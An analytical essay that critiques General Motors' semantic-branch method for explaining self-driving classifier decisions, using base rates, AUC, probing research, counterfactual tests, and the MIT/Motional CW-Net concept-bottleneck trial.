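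The figures of 0.98 and above may also be inflated by overlap between the training and test data. Ninety-four people riding for 20 minutes each produce about 20,500 separate stretches of 5.5 seconds. Goldman and colleagues added artificial samples to balance comfort and discomfort, which could at most double that number. Yet the explanation experiment used 90,491 samples, so the stretches must overlap. If a new one begins every half-second, neighbouring samples share ten of their eleven time steps, and a random split would put a near-copy of almost every test sample in the training set. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe do not state how they split the data.

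This experiment's sentences are readable but sometimes odd. Among eleven samples in the application, one is "user is uncomfortable because of dense road" and the next is "user is comfortable because of dense road", though both may name the event correctly.

The passengers' complaints also fit the vocabulary rather poorly. In the first study, Goldman and colleagues found that 26.7 per cent of the 633 requests for changes came within seven seconds after one of the events. The seven-second periods after the eleven events add up to 77 seconds, or 26 per cent of a five-minute ride. By this rough count, passengers complained at roughly the same rate after an event as at other times. The comparison is not exact because some events are not momentary, but it gives little support to sentences that attribute a complaint to the event.

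### Six conditions in the trajectory encoding

Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe did not compute semantic accuracy for the motorway classifier. They chose the trajectory encoding by expert judgement and called it the only reasonable choice, because the network has no information about the ego vehicle before the encoding and continues as an LSTM after it.

In Deo and Trivedi's network, the trajectory encoding is the first layer that combines the ego vehicle's track with the surrounding traffic, although earlier layers process the track itself. It is therefore a sensible place to look for conditions that relate the ego vehicle to its neighbours. However, the pooling before this layer discards some detail about where each neighbour is, and without figures for other layers, it is impossible to tell how much this loss matters.

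Unlike in the comfort experiment, the input did not include the labels. The branch has to recover "left lane faster" from a network that received only positions and was not trained to compare lanes. This makes the experiment the more interesting of the two, and its scores are lower.

| Semantic category | True in training set | True in test set | Explanation accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
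| Open road | 981,621 | 199,067 | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| Cut-in from the left | 45,472 | 11,984 | 0.744 | 0.752 |
| Cut-in from the right | 181,363 | 37,191 | 0.721 | 0.791 |
| Slowdown | 51,534 | 20,463 | 0.867 | 0.944 |
| Left lane faster | 3,117,826 | 806,516 | 0.787 | 0.866 |
| Right lane faster | 3,048,345 | 818,220 | 0.776 | 0.849 |

ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the branch's scores separate true cases from false ones. A program turns a score into a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cut-ins, which raises the hit rate, but also produces more false alarms. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one (ties count as half).

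For example, suppose two real cut-ins score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other moments score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The cut-in scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a cut-in and another moment, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of about 0.5. The branch's AUC for cut-ins from the left is 0.752, so it ranks such a cut-in above another moment about three times out of four. It ranks a moment with an open road above one without almost every time.

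This order of difficulty makes sense. Whether the network's input contains a vehicle ahead in the same lane depends only on current positions, while a cut-in also depends on which lane the vehicle came from. Noisy tracking sometimes puts vehicles in the wrong lane. If the four-second interval in the definition extends into the future, the branch must also predict some cut-ins before they happen. That alone could explain why both cut-in categories score lowest, but the application gives no breakdown by time to confirm it.

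The cut-in figures also come from far fewer events than samples. Deo and Trivedi sampled ten times a second, so a four-second cut-in contributes 40 samples. At that rate, the 11,984 left cut-in samples in the test set represent only about 300 cut-ins.

It is unclear how the researchers divided the motorway data. Deo and Trivedi describe a test set with a quarter of the trajectories, but *Beyond RMSE* (2022), which compares their model with human driving, gives the recommended split in their public code as 70 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing. In the application's counts, the training set has about 5 slowdowns for every 100 open roads, and the test set has about 10. Traffic was evidently denser in the test set, possibly because it contained more vehicles from the later, more congested part of each recording.

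### Accuracy against base rates

The accuracy of 0.744 for cut-ins from the left is lower than a program would achieve by always answering "no". Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe do not give the total number of test samples, but it must be at least 818,220, because the right lane is faster in that many. Only 11,984 test samples, at most 1.5 per cent, are cut-ins from the left, so the program would be right at least 98.5 per cent of the time without ever detecting one.

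The same program would be right at least 95.5 per cent of the time for cut-ins from the right and at least 97.5 per cent for slowdowns. The branch's accuracy is below all three figures. It does better on the open road, where always answering "no" might be right only 75.7 per cent of the time, although this figure too would rise with a larger test set. For the two lane-speed categories, the comparison depends entirely on the unknown size of the test set. If each neighbouring lane is faster about half the time, the test set has roughly 1.6 million samples, and the branch's accuracies near 0.78 are well above the 0.5 expected from always giving the same answer.

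This kind of rarity is a known problem in motorway data. *The Importance of Balanced Data Sets* (2020) analyses how a trajectory predictor depends on the mix of manoeuvres in its training data. The paper describes the Los Angeles recordings as at least as imbalanced in lane changes as its own German motorway data.

A trained branch would be unlikely to do so much worse than a constant "no", so "accuracy" in the application may not mean the plain share of correct answers. Researchers often instead average the hit rate, which is the share of true cases the program detects, and the correct-rejection rate, which is the share of false cases it rejects. A constant "no" scores only 0.5 on this measure, however rare the condition is.

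The published figures support this reading. Assume that the scores of true and false cases follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold lies halfway between their peaks. The hit rate and the correct-rejection rate are then equal, and one can calculate both from the AUC:

rate = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For the open road, the formula gives 0.942, and the reported accuracy is 0.940. For slowdowns it gives 0.870 against a reported 0.867, for cut-ins from the right 0.717 against 0.721, and for the left and right lanes 0.783 and 0.767 against 0.787 and 0.776. Only cut-ins from the left are well off, at 0.685 against 0.744. Five close matches out of six would be a strange coincidence if the accuracies were plain shares of correct answers in such an uneven test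 set. Most likely they are averages of the two rates, or come from a test set with equal numbers of true and false cases.

That keeps the branch from comparing poorly with a constant "no", but it creates another problem. A passenger who reads "because of a cut-in from the left" wants to know how often such a message is right. This is the precision, or hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms. *Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports both precision and accuracy for a classifier of drivers' manoeuvres, but Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe do not report precision.

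Suppose that 0.744 is both the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate for cut-ins from the left, and that the test set has the minimum size of 818,220. The branch then detects 0.744 × 11,984, or about 8,900, of the real cut-ins. It also raises a false alarm in 25.6 per cent of the other 806,236 samples, which is about 206,400 times. The precision is

8,900 / (8,900 + 206,400) ≈ 0.041,

so about 4 per cent of the reported cut-ins from the left would be real. The same calculation for the other conditions whose base rates have a known upper limit gives the following results.

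| Semantic category | Share of test samples, at most | "Always no" is right, at least | Precision, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 24.3% | 75.7% | 83% |
| Cut-in from the left | 1.5% | 98.5% | 4% |
| Cut-in from the right | 4.5% | 95.5% | 11% |
| Slowdown | 2.5% | 97.5% | 14% |

The precisions are upper limits under this assumption, because the condition would be false in every additional test sample. With 1.6 million samples, the precision for cut-ins from the left would drop to about 2 per cent.

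These percentages cover all moments of driving, but a display would mention a cut-in mainly when the classifier predicts braking, and cut-ins are presumably more common then. If one in ten predictions of braking followed a cut-in from the left, and the two rates stayed the same, the precision would be 24 per cent, so about three out of four such messages would still be wrong. An engineer could improve the precision by raising the threshold, but would then miss more real cut-ins. This trade-off depends on the shape of the ROC curve, which can't be worked out from the area under it alone.

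Sentences that combine several answers are even less reliable. For example, "brake because cut in from right and not lane slowdown" needs two correct answers. If the six answers had the accuracies in the table and their errors were independent, all six would be right in about 27 per cent of samples. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since both lane-speed conditions use the speed of the same preceding vehicle. The application gives no figure for how often the branch gets a combination right.

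### What the branch adds

For the motorway classifier, the obvious alternative to a trained branch is to run the functions while the car is driving. The functions define the labels, so their explanation accuracy is 1.0 by construction, and a trained branch can at best equal that. The functions require each vehicle's lane, but Deo and Trivedi's predictor already needs an on-board estimate of the lanes. Speeds can be calculated from successive positions. A program can do this arithmetic in far less time than a network needs for its forecast, so the branch offers no worthwhile saving.

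A branch is more useful when no formula exists. For a classifier that works from camera images, nobody can write a short function that computes "jaywalker" from pixels. But people can label thousands of images by hand, and a branch can learn from them to recognize jaywalkers in new ones. The branch would reuse what the classifier has already extracted from the image, which takes fewer resources than training a separate network. The comfort experiment uses labels of this kind but does not test this use of a branch, because its input already names the events.

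Some functions also need data that the car doesn't have yet. If the cut-in condition covers the next few seconds, a program can compute it for a recording, but on the road it can only predict it. The application's sentence about a vehicle that slowed down because another "might cut in" suits a branch that uses such a prediction, since "might" conveys the uncertainty.

The branch could also provide information about the classifier. Unlike a semantic function, it receives only the activation of one layer, so it can detect a condition only if that layer contains some information about it. An engineer could run both and look for disagreements. If the function detects a cut-in and the branch does not, the classifier may have missed it. But the branch has error rates of 20 to 28 per cent for four of the six conditions, so many disagreements would come from its own errors.

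Interpreting those mistakes would require comparing the branch with a network of similar size that learns the same six labels directly from the positions. The application does not include this comparison for the motorway. If the network recognized cut-ins from the left much better than the branch does, the classifier would have lost information about them before the trajectory encoding. If it did no better, the more likely cause would be the labels or the input, which covers only three seconds.

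## Whether a true condition is the reason for the decision

The sentence "brake because cut in from the right" rests on three premises:

1. A car has cut in from the right.
2. A semantic branch can read the cut-in from one of the classifier's layers.
3. The classifier predicts braking.

The conclusion that the classifier predicts braking because of the cut-in can be false even if all three premises are true. The ego vehicle may have been slowing for two seconds before the other car moved over, and the classifier may have predicted braking from that alone. The argument also needs the premise that the prediction depends on the cut-in, so that the classifier would have given braking a clearly lower probability for the same traffic without it. An explanation is faithful only if the output depended in this way on the condition the explanation names.

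Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe seem to want faithful explanations, since they write that users often want to know the reasoning by which a learning system reached its decision. But their tests only check whether the branch reproduces the labels. A branch could score 1.0 on all six categories even if the classifier ignored every one of them. One patent claim mentions counterfactual explanations, but the application doesn't describe changing the traffic and rerunning the classifier.

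An invented network with two units shows how a condition can be readable and idle. Let a be the rate at which the ego vehicle is slowing, and let b be 1 after a cut-in and 0 otherwise. If the score for braking is

3a + 0·b,

a branch can read the cut-in from the second unit without a single error, and the cut-in has no effect on the score. A trained network rarely has a weight of exactly zero, but it may hold the information for some other purpose. Deo and Trivedi's decoder uses the trajectory encoding both for the probabilities of the manoeuvres and for the ego vehicle's future positions. The speed of the left lane could affect where the network places the car after a lane change, and have little influence on whether it predicts one.

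### A dense road for both outcomes

Two sample sentences from the comfort experiment give "because of dense road" as the reason, one for discomfort and the other for comfort. If the dense road alone had determined the decision, the classifier would have made the same decision both times. The two inputs must also have differed in some way that neither sentence mentions.

The pair is not quite a contradiction, because dense traffic might make discomfort more likely at 50 kilometres per hour and less likely at walking pace. But then the reason is the traffic together with the speed, and the category gives only the traffic. When commenting on other examples, Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe add such details themselves, noting that the car was going relatively fast when the jaywalker appeared and that the distance to the car in front was very short in the cut-in example. The classifier receives both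 speed and distance, but neither is among the eight categories, so the template cannot print them.

"Left lane faster" has a related weakness, which is that it is true so often, in 806,516 test samples. A lane change fills at most eight seconds of labels, or 80 samples at ten per second, so it would take about 10,000 left lane changes to account for them all. The test set, which was estimated earlier at roughly 1.6 million samples, contains about 2,700 vehicles if each takes a minute to cross the filmed stretch. Each driver would have had to move left almost four times on average in that minute, so in most of the samples where the left lane was faster, the driver was evidently not moving into it.

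This shows that the condition isn't sufficient for the decision, though it may still be relevant. A passenger who asks why the car is about to change lane *now* presumably wants to know what has changed in the last ten seconds. The engine is running during every lane change, for example, but that doesn't explain why the car changes lane at that moment. A condition that holds half the time will also hold during about half of all lane changes by chance. In each of those cases, the passenger will be given an explanation that mentions the condition, and can look out of the window and see that it holds.

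A small table of counts would help here, but Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe give none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier predicts "left lane change" for 40,000 of 1.6 million samples, and that the left lane is faster in 800,000 of them. If 20,000 of the predictions are among those 800,000 samples, the classifier predicts a lane change equally often with and without the condition. If 30,000 are, the rates are 3.75 per cent with the condition and 1.25 per cent without it, so the condition is at least correlated with the prediction. Even the second result would not show what the classifier uses, because a faster left lane usually comes with other things, such as a slow vehicle ahead.

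### Where the cause gets lost

In the comfort classifier, the categories are easy to read in the early layers and are mostly gone by the last. The prediction could still depend on them, because a condition can have its full effect halfway through a network and leave no separate trace at the end. For example, a rule might output 1, predicting braking, after either a cut-in or a slowdown. We can't tell from the 1 which of them occurred, even though one of them produced it.

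The comparison with average activations can miss information that a layer still contains. This happens at the third pooling layer, where a trained branch does far better than the layer's semantic accuracy suggests. It is harder to argue that the last layers also contain such information, because trained branches do badly there too. A larger branch might recover more, but it would be unclear how much of that the branch had computed itself.

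Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues (2020), in *Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion*, start from exactly this loss. A red light, a crossing pedestrian and a stop sign all make a car brake, so the decision to brake no longer contains its precise cause. Their system, BEEF, therefore explains a decision from two sources at once. One is an activation v from the middle of the driving network, which still has details of the scene. The other is the decision itself, a list m of the positions the network predicts for the next two seconds. In its general form, the score for the i-th cause is

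cᵢ = mᵀ Tᵢ v,

where Tᵢ is a table with one trained weight for every pair of a number in m and a number in v. Such a weight can reward a particular combination, for example a path that comes to a halt and a pattern in the image typical of red lights. BEEF uses a slimmer version of the table with fewer weights.

Ben-Younes and colleagues tested this on 104 hours of human driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, with labels such as "stop for red light". They measured mean average precision, which is high when the frames with a given cause get higher scores for that cause than the other frames.

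| What the explanation module receives | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Third of the network's five blocks | 45.39 |
| Last block | 48.39 |
| Last block and the state of the turn signal | 49.98 |
| Third block and predicted path, simply joined | 46.64 |
| Third block and predicted path, combined as in BEEF | 50.96 |

BEEF did best with the third block and worse with earlier and later ones, which fits the idea that the middle of a network is a good place to look for causes. But the gain over the last block is modest, and more than half of it disappears when the rival module also receives the turn signal, which BEEF gets indirectly through the predicted path. There is no figure for how much these scores vary between training runs.

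Unlike the General Motors branch, BEEF's module receives the prediction. This is an improvement because the module can learn that "stop for red light" does not go with a path that continues through the junction. But the design still doesn't establish that a true condition is the reason for the decision. If the driving network brakes because of a shadow on the road while the light happens to be red, "stop for red light" matches the label and counts as correct.

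Ben-Younes and colleagues instead explicitly assume that when a network learns to imitate a human driver, the driver's justifications also explain the network's decisions. This assumption can fail, because a network can copy what drivers do without reacting to the same things. BEEF also trains the driving and the explaining together, which encourages the network to keep the causes readable, but the training does not make the predicted path depend on those causes.

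### What research on probes has found

A semantic branch is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished network to detect some property of its input. Language researchers encountered the same problem with probes.

A high score may reflect the probe's own ability to learn the task more than what the network represents. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language network, to name each word's part of speech. They then trained the probes on random tags instead, with each word in the vocabulary keeping the same tag wherever it occurs. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3 per cent of the real tags right and 92.8 per cent of the random ones, while a simpler, linear probe got 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. Hewitt and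 Liang call the difference between a probe's real and random scores selectivity. It is 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one, although the two score almost the same on the real task.

The check can also change which layer ranks higher. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe's semantic accuracy is less prone to memorising because it stores only one average per category, but their trained branches lack this protection. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes and warns that a probe with low selectivity may have exploited spurious features.

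A control task for the motorway branch could give each vehicle in the recordings a random yes-or-no label that stays the same across all its samples. If the training and test sets have no vehicles in common, the branch should classify about half of the test samples correctly. A much better score would mean that the same vehicles appear in both sets and the branch has learned to identify them, so the task would also show whether the data split is sound, which the application leaves unclear.

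Passing this test would show that the layer encodes the condition, but not that the classifier uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes detected a property such as a verb's tense about equally well whether or not the network's training task required it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from a network's activations to see whether the network's behaviour changed. They used BERT, a language network that predicts the words of a sentence. A probe reading BERT's activations could correctly tell whether a word begins a phrase 85.1 per cent of the time, against 59.3 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. Yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. A probe could identify detailed parts of speech about as well, at 89.5 per cent, but removing them cut word-prediction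 accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 per cent. Across the six properties tested, how well a probe could read a property had practically no correlation with how much removing it hurt word prediction.

Six properties is a small sample, and the result for phrases depends on the setting. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases begin lowered its score by 0.8 points, slightly more than removing random information did. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that the network may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, and that the remaining information was left over from there. The same could be true of a cut-in that a branch reads from the trajectory encoding.

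Removing a property is an imprecise test of whether a model uses it if the removal also deletes other information. Elazar and colleagues' method deleted hundreds of directions from the activations. For detailed parts of speech, deleting the same number of random directions was enough to lower word-prediction accuracy to 56.5 per cent. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, random deletions did even more damage than targeted ones for two of three properties. They got cleaner results with mean projection, which needs to remove only one direction per category. Removing detailed parts of speech this way lowered accuracy to 65.4 per cent, while random removal left it at 93.9. BERT's word prediction therefore does depend on parts of speech, though much less than the drop to 12.3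 per cent had suggested.

Mean projection would be easy to apply to the motorway classifier. The engineer averages the trajectory encoding over the samples in which the left lane is faster, averages it again over the others, and takes the difference d between the two averages. For a sample with encoding h, the cleaned encoding is

h′ = h − ((h · d) / (d · d)) d.

For example, if an encoding has two numbers, its average might be (0.8, 0.3) when the left lane is faster and (0.2, 0.3) when it isn't. The difference d is then (0.6, 0), and removing that direction turns a sample at (0.7, 0.5) into (0, 0.5). The first number becomes 0 in every sample, so both averages become (0, 0.3). The engineer feeds the changed encodings to the decoder and compares the probabilities of a left lane change with the original ones. As a control, the engineer repeats the test with a random direction removed instead.

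If the probabilities hardly change, the explanation "because the left lane is faster" is doubtful, at least for what happens after this layer. If they fall, the removed direction may still have contained something correlated with the condition, such as the speed of the preceding vehicle. To address this, Elazar and colleagues give the network the correct labels back, retrain only the later layers and see whether its performance recovers.

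### Changing the traffic and rerunning the classifier

A more direct test leaves the activations alone and changes the traffic. Let x be a recorded sample in which the left lane is faster and the classifier predicts a left lane change. An engineer lowers the speeds in the left lane until the semantic function returns 0, calls the result x′, and computes

Δ = P(left lane change | x) − P(left lane change | x′).

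The following numbers are invented. The preceding vehicle drives at 10 metres per second, and in the left lane two cars ahead drive at 13 and 11. The engineer slows both left-lane cars in steps of 1 metre per second. The last three columns give the probability of a left lane change for three imaginary classifiers.

| Mean speed in left lane (m/s) | Left lane faster? | Uses the comparison | Uses left-lane speed | Ignores the left lane |
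|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | yes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 11 | yes | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 10 | no | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 9 | no | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

All three classifiers give the same prediction for the original traffic, and the semantic function gives the same reason for it. That reason is false for the classifier that ignores the left lane, but right for the one that uses the comparison, since its probability drops sharply exactly where the condition stops being true. The remaining classifier does respond to the left lane, but its probability doesn't change abruptly at 10 metres per second, so "because traffic in the left lane is fast" would describe it better.

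The condition compares two speeds, so the engineer can also make it false by speeding up the preceding vehicle. If slowing the left lane from 12 to 9 metres per second lowers the probability only from 0.40 to 0.37, while speeding up the preceding vehicle from 10 to 13 lowers it to 0.15, then the classifier was responding to the slow vehicle ahead and not to "left lane faster", even though that condition was true.

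Deo and Trivedi's network receives positions, so the engineer has to rewrite a car's whole track to change its speed. Each track has fifteen positions 0.2 seconds apart and spans 2.8 seconds. To make a car 2 metres per second slower, the engineer can keep its present position and shift the older ones forward, the oldest by 5.6 metres. Keeping the oldest position instead would put the car 5.6 metres further back now. This would change the gaps in the left lane as well as the speeds, and might move the car into a different cell of the grid.

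Changing the input can also easily produce impossible traffic. If the engineer slows only the cars ahead to 3 metres per second, the cars behind will soon drive through them. The network was not trained on such input, so its output may have little to do with how it works in ordinary traffic. The smallest change that flips the semantic function is therefore the safest. As a control, the engineer can make an equally large change that should matter little, such as one to a car far behind in the right lane.

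Removing a vehicle raises a similar difficulty, because the network still needs some input in its place. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, point out that zeros, averages and random substitutes all carry a signal too. They solved this by cutting the link between the two vehicles inside the network. In Deo and Trivedi's grid, an empty cell is an ordinary input, since even with ten neighbours 29 of the 39 cells are empty. But removal is the wrong test for "left lane faster", because that function also returns 0 when the lane is empty.

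A result of zero needs care too. Suppose the probability of braking is 0.1 in free traffic and 0.8 if one car cuts in, if another slows down, or if both happen. When both happen, removing either car changes nothing, because the other is enough. Shapley values deal with this by averaging a car's effect over all combinations of the other cars being present or absent. Here each car gets

½ (0.8 − 0.1) + ½ (0.8 − 0.8) = 0.35.

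Makansi and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each vehicle or pedestrian improves a predictor's accuracy. On two datasets of pedestrian and mixed traffic and on the large driving dataset nuScenes, the predictors they tested used only the past track of the road user whose path they were predicting. For such a predictor, the explanation "because another car cut in" is always false, even if a semantic function detects cut-ins reliably. On recordings of team sport, where players constantly react to each other, the same kinds of predictor did use the neighbouring players.

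The result doesn't carry over directly to Deo and Trivedi's network, whose error fell by about 30 per cent when it received the neighbours' tracks. But it does suggest how a condition can be true without being the reason for the network's decision. A driver who notices that the left lane is faster may start drifting towards it before the network makes its prediction. If the network then predicts the lane change from the drift alone, slowing the left lane in the input won't change its prediction, even though the lane's speed was the driver's reason for moving.

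Newer predictors make more use of the neighbours, but in a way that is hard to explain. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, found that a few surrounding road users improve a prediction, many others make it worse, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The road users the network relied on also varied considerably between training runs of the same model. A semantic function receives only the traffic, so it returns the same reason for every run and can't be faithful to all of them if they depend on different cars. A faithful explanation would sometimes have to name a car that shouldn't influence the prediction, which would baffle passengers but is what an engineer needs to know.

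### What a justification is good for

The General Motors sentences can reasonably be defended on the grounds that passengers may not need to know the cause of a decision. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state and represent how its input caused its behaviour, from rationalizations, which justify the behaviour afterwards. They say explanations can help people accept the vehicle, anticipate what it will do, and communicate with it. They think a rationalization can help with acceptance but is less useful for the other two purposes.

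Their own system gives introspective explanations. The driving network weights the regions of the camera image, and the explanation program either uses the same weights or is penalized in training for departing from them. In one scene, the driving network put weight on the vehicle in front, and the introspective version's explanation was that the car in front was moving slowly, while the explanation from the version without this link was that the car was turning right.

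Human judges hardly noticed such differences overall. For each version, three people rated explanations of 250 video clips, and an explanation passed if at least two of them found it correct. The rationalizations passed in 64.0 per cent of cases, and the two introspective versions in 62.4 and 66.0 per cent. The best and worst versions differ by nine clips, which could be due to chance. The judges also could not assess faithfulness, because they could compare an explanation with the scene but not with the network. Even the training examples came from observers whom the researchers had asked to imagine they were driving instructors.

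A plausible reason and a faithful one can look the same to a passenger, and the plausible one may be enough for a passenger who only wants reassurance that the car's behaviour makes sense. The explanation in the motorway example is also defensible because "the left lane is faster" is a sensible guess at the human driver's motive, whatever the network used.

The defence weakens when someone acts on the explanation. A passenger who has read "because the left lane is faster" several times will expect no lane change when the left lane is slow, and will be wrong if the prediction never depended on that lane's speed. An engineer who reads "because cut in from the right", given for an incorrect prediction of braking, will examine how the program handles cut-ins and may waste time there when the fault is elsewhere.

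By Kim and colleagues' definition, the semantic branch is introspective insofar as it reads the classifier's internal state, but nobody has shown that what it reads caused the prediction. A semantic function run on its own never receives the decision, so it is not even a rationalization of it. An honest display could leave out "because" and print "Left lane change expected. The left lane is faster." General Motors could then rerun its classifier on altered recordings, one category at a time, and restore "because" for the categories where the predictions change.

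## Classifiers that must decide through named concepts

Rerunning a finished classifier on altered traffic shows, after the fact, whether its prediction depends on a condition. Engineers can also build that dependence in from the start. A concept bottleneck is a network in two parts. The first part, g, turns the input x into scores for a set of named concepts, and the second part, h, computes the decision y from those scores alone:

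c = g(x), y = h(c).

The name "concept bottleneck" comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues. The concept scores are the only connection from x to y, so two inputs with the same scores always get the same decision. The General Motors classifier would make the same predictions if its semantic branch were deleted, but a bottleneck model can't make any without its concept scores, because they are the only input to h.

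An invented planner shows what this buys. It can continue or stop, and it gives each option a reward of

1 × "making progress" − 3 × "approaching stopped vehicle" − 4 × "close to cyclist".

| | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Making progress | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Close to cyclist | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Reward if the stopped-vehicle scores were 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
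| Reward if the cyclist scores were 0 | −1.2 | −0.5 |

The planner stops because −0.9 is the higher reward. It would continue if the stopped-vehicle scores were zero, but it would still stop if the cyclist scores were zero. So "because it is approaching a stopped vehicle" faithfully explains this decision, and a reader can check that with two lines of arithmetic.

The check is still needed, because a concept in a bottleneck can also have no effect on the decision, if its weight is 0 or its score is the same for both options. A display that lists the highest scores could still include that concept. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving network that activates a "passenger pickup" concept that doesn't affect what the car does.

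### A concept layer inside Motional's planner

MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, ran the most thorough trial of this idea on a real car. Their paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024), introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). *Nature* published the final version on 2 September 2026. In this work, the ego vehicle is the self-driving car itself, not a neighbouring car with a human driver.

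Motional's planner works by choosing among candidates. A generator proposes a number of trajectories, each one a path with its timing. A neural network processes them together with the scene, its final layer gives every candidate a reward, and the car follows the candidate with the highest one. CW-Net inserts a concept classifier just before this last step and puts a new reward layer behind it. In outline, with a single layer for each step, the calculation for candidate k is

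cₖ = σ(W zₖ + b), rₖ = v · cₖ,

where zₖ is the planner's activation for that candidate, W, b and v are trained weights, and σ squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1. The scores have to differ between candidates in this scheme. If "close to cyclist" were a single number for the whole scene, it would add the same amount to every reward and could never change the choice.

The planner's earlier layers stay frozen, and only the new parts learn. They have two targets. The concept scores should match labels that describe each scene, and the new rewards should lead to the same choices as the old ones. A loss with both aims has the form

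−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ + λ · (cross-entropy between concept scores and labels),

where qₖ is the probability the original planner assigns to candidate k, pₖ is the probability the new reward layer assigns to it, and λ sets the balance. If λ is small, training produces good driving with loosely named concepts. If it is large, the names fit better but the driving may suffer. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data comprised 130 million examples, each with several labeled concepts.

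Driving performance apparently declined very little. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) puts the difference in driving capability at less than 1 per cent compared with leading driving algorithms. Tomov works for Motional and is a senior author of the paper.

CW-Net keeps the original planner's frozen layers but makes decisions with a new reward layer trained to imitate the original planner. The MIT News statement that the method does not alter the original model is therefore true only of the frozen layers. Two planners can get almost the same overall driving score and still brake at different moments, or at the same moment for different reasons, so the concepts explain only the planner that contains them. If a company left its original planner in charge and ran CW-Net alongside it, the display would show CW-Net's reasons for decisions made by the original planner.

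### Three unexpected stops

Kenny and his colleagues installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. They used an earlier, experimental version of the planner, which Tomov described as competitive but with notable gaps. That made it a good test case, since explanations matter most when a car does something its driver doesn't expect.

In one of the cases, the car stopped near parked cars. Kenny and colleagues mention in a footnote that this run used a parallel variant of CW-Net, whose concepts do not feed into the decision. As with the General Motors branch, the design therefore did not guarantee that the display showed the reason for the stop.

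In the second case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the cause. CW-Net's display showed a high score for a stopped vehicle ahead, though there was none. The researchers removed the cone and the car stopped again, which refutes the driver's theory. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle based on its training data.

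Given correct sensor data, a semantic function would have returned 0 for "stopped vehicle ahead", which is true of the road but doesn't help explain why the car stopped. The faithful explanation was "stopped vehicle ahead", even though that was false, and only a method that reads the planner could have produced it.

But removing the cone only rules out the cone, and does not show that the planner represented a vehicle. The concept's score might have been high because it had become a general signal that the car should stop, to which training had attached the nearest available name. The 2024 version of the paper gives some reason to worry about this, as it reports an accuracy of 54 per cent for the concept classifier, a precision of 23 per cent and a recall (hit rate) of 77 per cent. If these figures come from one pooled count, we can work out the rest. Of 1,000 judgements, about 164 would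 concern concepts that are present, and the classifier would detect 126 of these and miss 38. It would also raise 422 false alarms, in about half of the cases where the concept is absent. Always answering "absent" would be right 84 per cent of the time. If the figures are averages over concepts instead, these counts do not hold, but the precision alone still means that most high scores were wrong.

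MIT News calls the explanations accurate, but The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the supplementary results of the *Nature* version also show errors in concept classification. If the error rate is close to the 2024 rate, hallucination isn't needed to explain a high score for an absent vehicle. A direct test would set only that score to zero for all candidates, as in the table above, and check whether the planner still chooses to stop.

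In the third case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The score for "close to cyclist" was low, which made the driver more cautious. Later analysis justified this caution. MIT News writes that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, but Tomov and The Rundown specify that the car's perception system did detect the cyclist and the experimental planner was not set up to receive that information. The planner chose trajectories that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking system stopped the car.

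This is the study's best evidence for extracting reasons from the planner. A semantic function for "cyclist ahead" would have returned 1 and confirmed the driver's mistake. One low score is weak evidence, since a recall of 77 per cent means the classifier misses nearly a quarter of the concepts that are present. But the score prompted someone to investigate, and an explanation may not need to do more than that in this kind of testing.

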